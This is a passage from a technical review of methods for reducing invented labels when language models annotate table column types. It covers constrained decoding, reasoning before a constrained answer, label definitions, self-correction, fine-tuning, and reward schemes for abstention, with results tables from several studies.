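Each *Z* is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at one step along the path to the correct answer. No *Z* can be greater than 1, so the correct answer's probability can only rise or stay the same. For MovieDirector, the first *Z* is 0.90 and the rest are 1, which gives 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33.

The proof fails if the constraint excludes the correct answer, which could happen if the tree was built from an old copy of DBpedia or if a short candidate list misses the right type. If the tree has no entry for "I do not know", the model cannot abstain and has to guess.

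Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and letter puzzles. Blocking invalid answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. They attribute most earlier reports that constraints hurt performance to differences in prompts or output formats between the constrained and unconstrained models.

Xu and Bouyarmane's tests are closer to annotation, because the model had to assign one label from a list to a short text. Banking77 has 77 labels for questions to a bank, and CLINC150 has 150 for requests to a digital assistant. The prompts listed the labels and were the same with and without the constraint.

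| Accuracy | Banking77, free | Banking77, constrained | CLINC150, free | CLINC150, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.8% | 24.8% | 8.8% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8% | 56.8% | 72.4% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 71.6% | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.2% | 81.3% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained the most from the constraint. On Banking77, only 6.6% of its free answers matched a permitted label, and 73% of those were correct, so its overall accuracy was 4.8%. With the constraint, every answer was valid and 25% were correct. Overall accuracy therefore rose fivefold, while *p*, the share of valid answers that were correct, fell by two-thirds.

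On CLINC150, the constraint lowered the accuracy of three models, which seems to contradict the proof. This is probably because Xu and Bouyarmane matched free answers to the list approximately, so a model got credit for the right label even if its spelling or punctuation was slightly off. Under the constraint, the same model had to follow the official spelling from the first token, and a small difference could lead it to the wrong label. Approximate matching is a form of remapping, so the experiment compares two remedies.

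Cook and Song found smaller effects. They compared several ways of getting labels from eleven open models on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels, and the choice of method rarely made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. However, replacing each label with a single-token code, such as a letter, lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points on average. This is a reason to build the tree from real class names, even though codes are faster.

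The probabilities in the tree can also recover some of the warning that an invented label used to provide. Cook and Song measured how often a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. The rate was 74–77% for confidence scores from the tree, compared with 57–66% for scores from asking the model how confident it was or from repeating the question. Their tasks didn't depend on recalled knowledge, so the tree's scores may be less useful for DBpedia types.

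### Free reasoning, constrained answer

If the mask applied from the first token, a reasoning model could write nothing except a permitted label. It couldn't list candidates, recall related facts or reject an idea. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) sets out the problem with probabilities. The chance of an answer *A* is a sum over every chain of thought *R* that the model might write:

P(*A*) = Σ P(*A* given *R*) × P(*R*)

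Constraining the whole output changes both factors and may rule out a sound chain of thought because of a minor formatting detail. Constraining only the answer leaves P(*R*) unchanged, because the software turns on the mask only after the marker that ends the reasoning.

*From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) illustrates the risk of constraining more than the answer. In its test, a model had to write its reflections on its own work in a fixed structure, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. The structure turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones and 11 wrong answers into correct ones, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

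Reasoning without any constraint has its own drawback. Xu and Bouyarmane also had models write up to 300 tokens of reasoning before choosing a label. The next table shows the share of unconstrained answers that matched no permitted label. TREC sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, and MASSIVE sorts spoken commands.

| Off-list answers | TREC, 42 labels | MASSIVE, 59 labels | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
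|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct answer | 3.6% | 2.5% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after reasoning | 16.2% | 13.8% | 23.0% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B, direct answer | 57.5% | 13.7% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B, after reasoning | 66.5% | 31.7% | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, direct answer | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, after reasoning | 63.4% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Off-list answers became more common after reasoning in nine of the twelve comparisons, each within a single model. This is some of the most direct evidence available on reasoning and off-list labels, but the prompts listed the labels, so these answers are failures to follow instructions. The models were also prompted to think step by step rather than using a trained reasoning mode.

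Many of these answers seem to have been right in substance. TREC's labels have an unusual format, such as "LOC:city" for a question about a city. When Xu and Bouyarmane applied the mask to Gemma 3's final answers on TREC, the model's accuracy after reasoning rose from 22.9% to 58.2%, so more than half of the off-list answers must have become correct.

With the mask in place, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on all four datasets, including from 41.6% to 63.1% on TREC, but lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on all four, from 72.9% to 60.4% on TREC and by less on the others. Since every constrained answer was valid, these differences come entirely from how well the models chose among real labels.

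The switch from free reasoning to constrained answer can also fail. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), which uses the same two-phase approach to mark passages in a text, describes two ways this can happen. First, a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning never reaches the constrained phase and leaves an empty answer, which an evaluator of column types would count as unparseable. Second, some models can skip the reasoning and answer at once. Software that applies the constraint only after the end-of-reasoning marker would then leave the whole answer unconstrained, and an invented label could get through. The solution is to let the model begin only with the marker that opens its reasoning or with a permitted answer.

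## Fine-tuning, self-correction and learning to abstain

Listing labels or masking tokens leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model on columns with known types, have it review its own answers, or reward it for saying "I do not know". The main studies of these remedies report accuracy or F1, but not how often the model invents a label.

### Definitions that the model writes

A model can misuse a label even when the prompt lists it, because each dataset uses its labels slightly differently. Korini and Bizer (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Generation and Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Column Type Annotation*, tested whether adding a definition of each label helps. GPT-4o wrote the definitions in four ways:

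- Initial: it defined the label from memory.
- Demonstration: it saw three example columns before writing.
- Comparative: it saw columns that the model had mislabelled and wrote tips for telling the confused labels apart.
- Refined: it rewrote a demonstration definition after seeing the errors made with it.

The test columns came from SOTAB (824 columns, 50 labels), Limaye (107 columns, 26 DBpedia labels) and WikiTURL (878 columns, 66 labels). Every prompt listed the permitted labels. Korini and Bizer scored answers outside that list as errors and did not count them separately.

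| GPT-4o, F1 | SOTAB | Limaye | WikiTURL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 80.9 | 82.6 | 70.0 |
| Five worked examples | 81.8 | 89.4 | 63.7 |
| Initial definitions | 79.3 | 82.8 | 69.8 |
| Demonstration definitions | 82.6 | 86.8 | 72.2 |
| Comparative definitions | 83.7 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| Refined definitions | 85.4 | 88.4 | 72.4 |

Definitions written from memory did not help, presumably because they added no information GPT-4o didn't already have. The definitions that did help drew on labelled columns. The WikiTURL prompts in the table also showed how the labels fit into a hierarchy, and that made more difference than any definition. Without the hierarchy, GPT-4o scored 55.3.

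On SOTAB, the labels-only run used 270,000 tokens and cost $0.87. Refined definitions took about 1.4 million tokens to prepare and 1.6 million to use. They raised F1 by 4.5 points but cost $7.77 in total, about nine times as much.

### Asking for a second look

Korini and Bizer also tried self-correction. In a second call, they gave the model the label list, the table and its first answers, and told it to explain and correct those answers. This lowered the score in 20 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The score of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell by as much as 16.5 points on Limaye.

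GPT-4o's F1 on SOTAB rose from 83.7 to 87.1 when the reviewing call included comparative tips for the labels in the first answers. The same set-up lowered its score on WikiTURL by 5.5 points, so the gain may not carry over to other tables.

A majority vote over three runs was no better, scoring 80.0 on SOTAB. This suggests that GPT-4o repeated many of its errors from run to run.

In these reviews, the reviewer could check labels against the label list, but in open recall it would have only the same memory that produced FreshwaterLake.

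### Fine-tuning on labelled columns

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. Korini and Bizer used at most 20 columns per label, which came to 698 tables for SOTAB. Each example paired a table and the list of labels with the correct answer.

| F1 | SOTAB, before | SOTAB, after | WikiTURL, before | WikiTURL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 77.9 | 31.8 | 62.5 |
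| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.4 | 86.4 | 57.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4 | 87.0 | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 87.8 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most. Adding refined definitions to the fine-tuned GPT-4o's prompts raised its SOTAB score to 91.8, the best in the study. Training a model to give a definition as the reason for each label worked less well, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.4 on SOTAB when trained this way.

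Fine-tuning GPT-4o on SOTAB cost $47.40, but the tuned model needed only a short prompt. Korini and Bizer estimate that fine-tuning becomes cheaper than using refined definitions after about 9,400 columns.

### Training on several wordings

A fine-tuned model can depend on the exact wording of its training prompts. Meng and colleagues studied this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. If a layer of the model holds a *d* × *d* matrix of weights *W*, LoRA leaves *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* (*d* × *r*) and *B* (*r* × *d*):

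adapted weights = *W* + *A* × *B*

This means training 2*rd* numbers instead of *d*². If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, the value Meng and colleagues used, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

They trained three open models on prompts with either one wording or three, then tested them on two wordings not used in training. One was a plain paraphrase, and the other surrounded the instruction with chatter such as "Anyway, give it a try, I guess?" The scores below are for FLAN-T5 XXL on VizNet, a collection with 78 labels, after training on 0.5% of the labelled columns.

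| Weighted F1 | Main training wording | Paraphrase | Chatty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.381 | 0.318 | 0.199 |
| Trained on one wording | 0.595 | 0.553 | 0.522 |
| Trained on three wordings | 0.630 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

Training on three wordings nearly eliminated the differences between wordings, but it also tripled the number of training prompts. Meng and colleagues controlled for this on SOTAB by training the three-wording models on only a third of the columns. The benefit was then smaller. For the largest of the three models, the gap between wordings shrank from nearly 4 points to 2.3.

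After training on one wording that updated all its weights, Llama 3.1 8B still scored an average of 58 points lower on the two new wordings, a paraphrase and a chatty version. Training on three wordings raised its score on the paraphrase to match its score on the training wording, and raised its score on the chatty version by 33 points.

Meng and colleagues ran every answer through ArcheType's software, which remaps off-list labels to permitted ones, so their scores don't measure how many labels the models invented. The results are still a reason for caution when comparing reasoning and chat models, because a difference measured with one prompt could mean only that the wording suited one model better.

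### When the labels are new to the model

In both studies the prompts listed the labels, so training could teach the models how to use labels without memorising them. Training a model to recall labels without a list means teaching it new facts, which can damage its recall of old ones.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much new knowledge increases hallucination, using 3,000 fictional people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major subject. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000.

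The comparison runs replaced the training questions for one attribute with questions about people who had not appeared in the model's earlier training. The test questions stayed the same, and all of them were about facts from that earlier training.

| Attribute with new facts | Accuracy on that attribute, familiar facts only | Accuracy on that attribute, new facts | Accuracy on real-world questions, new facts |
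|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.549 | 0.252 | 0.179 |
| Death year | 0.650 | 0.322 | 0.168 |
| Major | 0.519 | 0.244 | 0.165 |
| University | 0.442 | 0.179 | 0.143 |

Accuracy fell by more than half on the affected attribute. It also fell on unrelated real-world questions, where it was 0.199 after training on familiar facts only. When Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts, accuracy on the affected type of fact fell by an average of 37%.

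The mix of new and familiar facts mattered more than the number of new ones. Even a small set of new facts did severe damage if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same type. Keeping some familiar facts made the decline much more gradual.

Dang and colleagues link the errors to attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next. After training on new facts, the models gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly through similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that shared most of their words with the training questions but asked something different, and by only 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words.

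The proposed remedy, KnownPatch, puts a batch of familiar facts at the end of training. When these facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same facts in at random worked less well.

For DBpedia, this suggests that fine-tuning only on obscure classes could make a model worse at recalling the class Lake. Column-typing prompts would be especially vulnerable because they share nearly all their words apart from the cell values. A developer could include columns with familiar classes, save some for the end, and test the familiar classes before and after training.

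The parallel is imperfect because each fictional person had their own facts, while one class name applies to many columns, so a model may learn class names more easily. Dang and colleagues also counted wrong answers rather than invented ones. Their data contained only 50 universities, and a model that forgot someone's university may well have named another real one. If the vocabulary fits in the prompt or a constrained decoder, supplying it there avoids the risk.

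### Rewarding steps that agree

A model may have stored a fact and still get it wrong partway through a chain of thought. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, looked for such errors in 2,500 answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to training problems used mainly for mathematical reasoning. A larger model found the false step in each wrong answer and turned it into a separate question. If the original model answered that question correctly, it had known the fact. These cases made up about two-thirds of its errors, and facts it did not know made up 11%. Unknown facts would probably cause a larger share of the errors with an obscure vocabulary.

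Hu and colleagues' remedy, SSC-GRPO, builds on a common reinforcement-learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ordinary GRPO applies the same advantage to every step of an answer. SSC-GRPO adjusts it step by step:

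1. The model compares each step with each of the other chains of thought in the group. It scores +1 if the other chain supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 otherwise.
2. The software adds up these scores, multiplying each by 0.8 if the other chain reached the correct answer and by 0.2 if it did not.
3. In a chain with a positive advantage, steps with higher totals than their neighbours get more credit. In a chain with a negative advantage, steps with lower totals get more blame.

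The adjustment is small. A step one standard deviation from its chain's average gains or loses 5%, and no step can gain or lose more than 20%.

| Average score on seven tests | GRPO | Best competing method | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 45.5 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.3 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.3 | 44.0 | 45.5 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, about two-thirds of the gain over GRPO came from one mathematics competition, where the model solved five more of the 30 problems. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer, the three models gained between 0.6 and 1.7 points over GRPO. Each training step took over 40% longer.

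Errors on known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers. The 22.8% was measured before any of this training, so ordinary GRPO might have achieved part of the reduction. Errors from missing knowledge barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.2%. None of the tests involved a label vocabulary.

Agreement is a poor guide to correctness when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model writes eight chains of thought about a column of film directors, and each chain has one step that names the class, which should be MovieDirector.

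| Chains that choose FilmDirector | Total for a step naming MovieDirector | Total for a step naming FilmDirector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.6 | −2.6 |
| 7 of 8 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 of 8 | – | 1.4 |

The method works as intended when the chains are evenly split. When seven of the eight chains are wrong, the only correct step has a negative total, so it gets less credit than the uncontroversial steps around it. Its chain as a whole still has a positive advantage. When all eight chains choose FilmDirector, they get the same reward, so training does not correct the error.

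*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same weakness affects any check that samples several answers and looks for disagreement. A lookup in DBpedia would reject FilmDirector however often the model repeated it.

### The threshold for answering

Because rewards based only on accuracy favour guessing, several recent methods give abstention a reward of its own. If a correct answer earns *c*, an abstention *a* and a wrong answer *w*, and the model's answer has a probability *q* of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when:

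*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *w* > *a*

Rearranged, this is:

*q* > (*a* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.9 | −1 | 5% |

When abstaining scores zero and an error scores −λ, the confidence threshold for answering is λ / (1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this form.

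*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that falls as more of the model's attempts at a question succeed, from 1 if all fail to −1 if all succeed. Abstaining still gets a higher reward than answering only when fewer than half the attempts succeed, but the difference is larger for very easy and very hard questions.

### The cost in coverage

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They compared this with a binary reward that gave −1 to both errors and abstentions. The figures below are averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without search. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers.

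| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-way | 28.6% | 70.6% | 99% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 32% | 59% |

Llama's coverage fell by about half and Qwen's by two-thirds. For each correct answer lost, Llama avoided between seven and eight wrong ones and Qwen nearly six. This trade-off is worthwhile if a person can label the remaining columns, but not otherwise.

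Choosing a different point on this trade-off is harder than the formula suggests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes separate training runs with different rewards for abstaining. When the reward was −1, the same as for an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%, coverage dropped sharply. Raising the reward further, up to 0, made little difference. *KARL* (2026) reports that models can also learn to abstain on every question. All the answers in a group then earn the same reward, so learning stops.

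A model can also keep answering instead of learning to abstain if training makes it accurate enough. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model was trained on school mathematics with a penalty for wrong answers that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. Its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 training steps, so it kept answering.

A more flexible approach is to state the required accuracy in the prompt and train one model to follow it. Earlier attempts failed, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, according to He and colleagues. If half a group abstains and half answers wrongly, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. Removing the division makes the advantages reflect the size of the penalty, but the developer then has to scale down the largest penalties to keep training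 stable.

With this change, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the stated accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. It did much worse on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, where its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. Under He and colleagues' scoring rule, the model would have scored higher on that test by never answering.

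Terven and colleagues had more success training a separate selector to decide which answers to release than training the answering model. On trivia questions, a simpler confidence filter released 20.2% of Qwen3-14B's answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The selector released 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Reinforcement learning on the answering model, with only 504 questions, gave no consistent benefit. On a second dataset, the selector did worse than abstaining on every question.

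None of these experiments used column typing. When the vocabulary is fixed, a lookup already catches every invented label, so a selector would be most useful for catching labels that are valid but wrong, such as River. A system with a selector could use SemTab's option to answer "I do not know" for the columns it held back.

A developer could also use the lookup during training and penalise invented labels more than wrong valid ones. Suppose a model gives FilmDirector a 45% chance of being correct and Person a 20% chance, and FilmDirector would be an invented label if it were wrong. If a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong valid label loses 0.2 and an invented label loses 3, FilmDirector has an expected score of −1.2 and Person has 0.04. The model would score better by answering Person, which exists in DBpedia but gives little information about a column of film directors.
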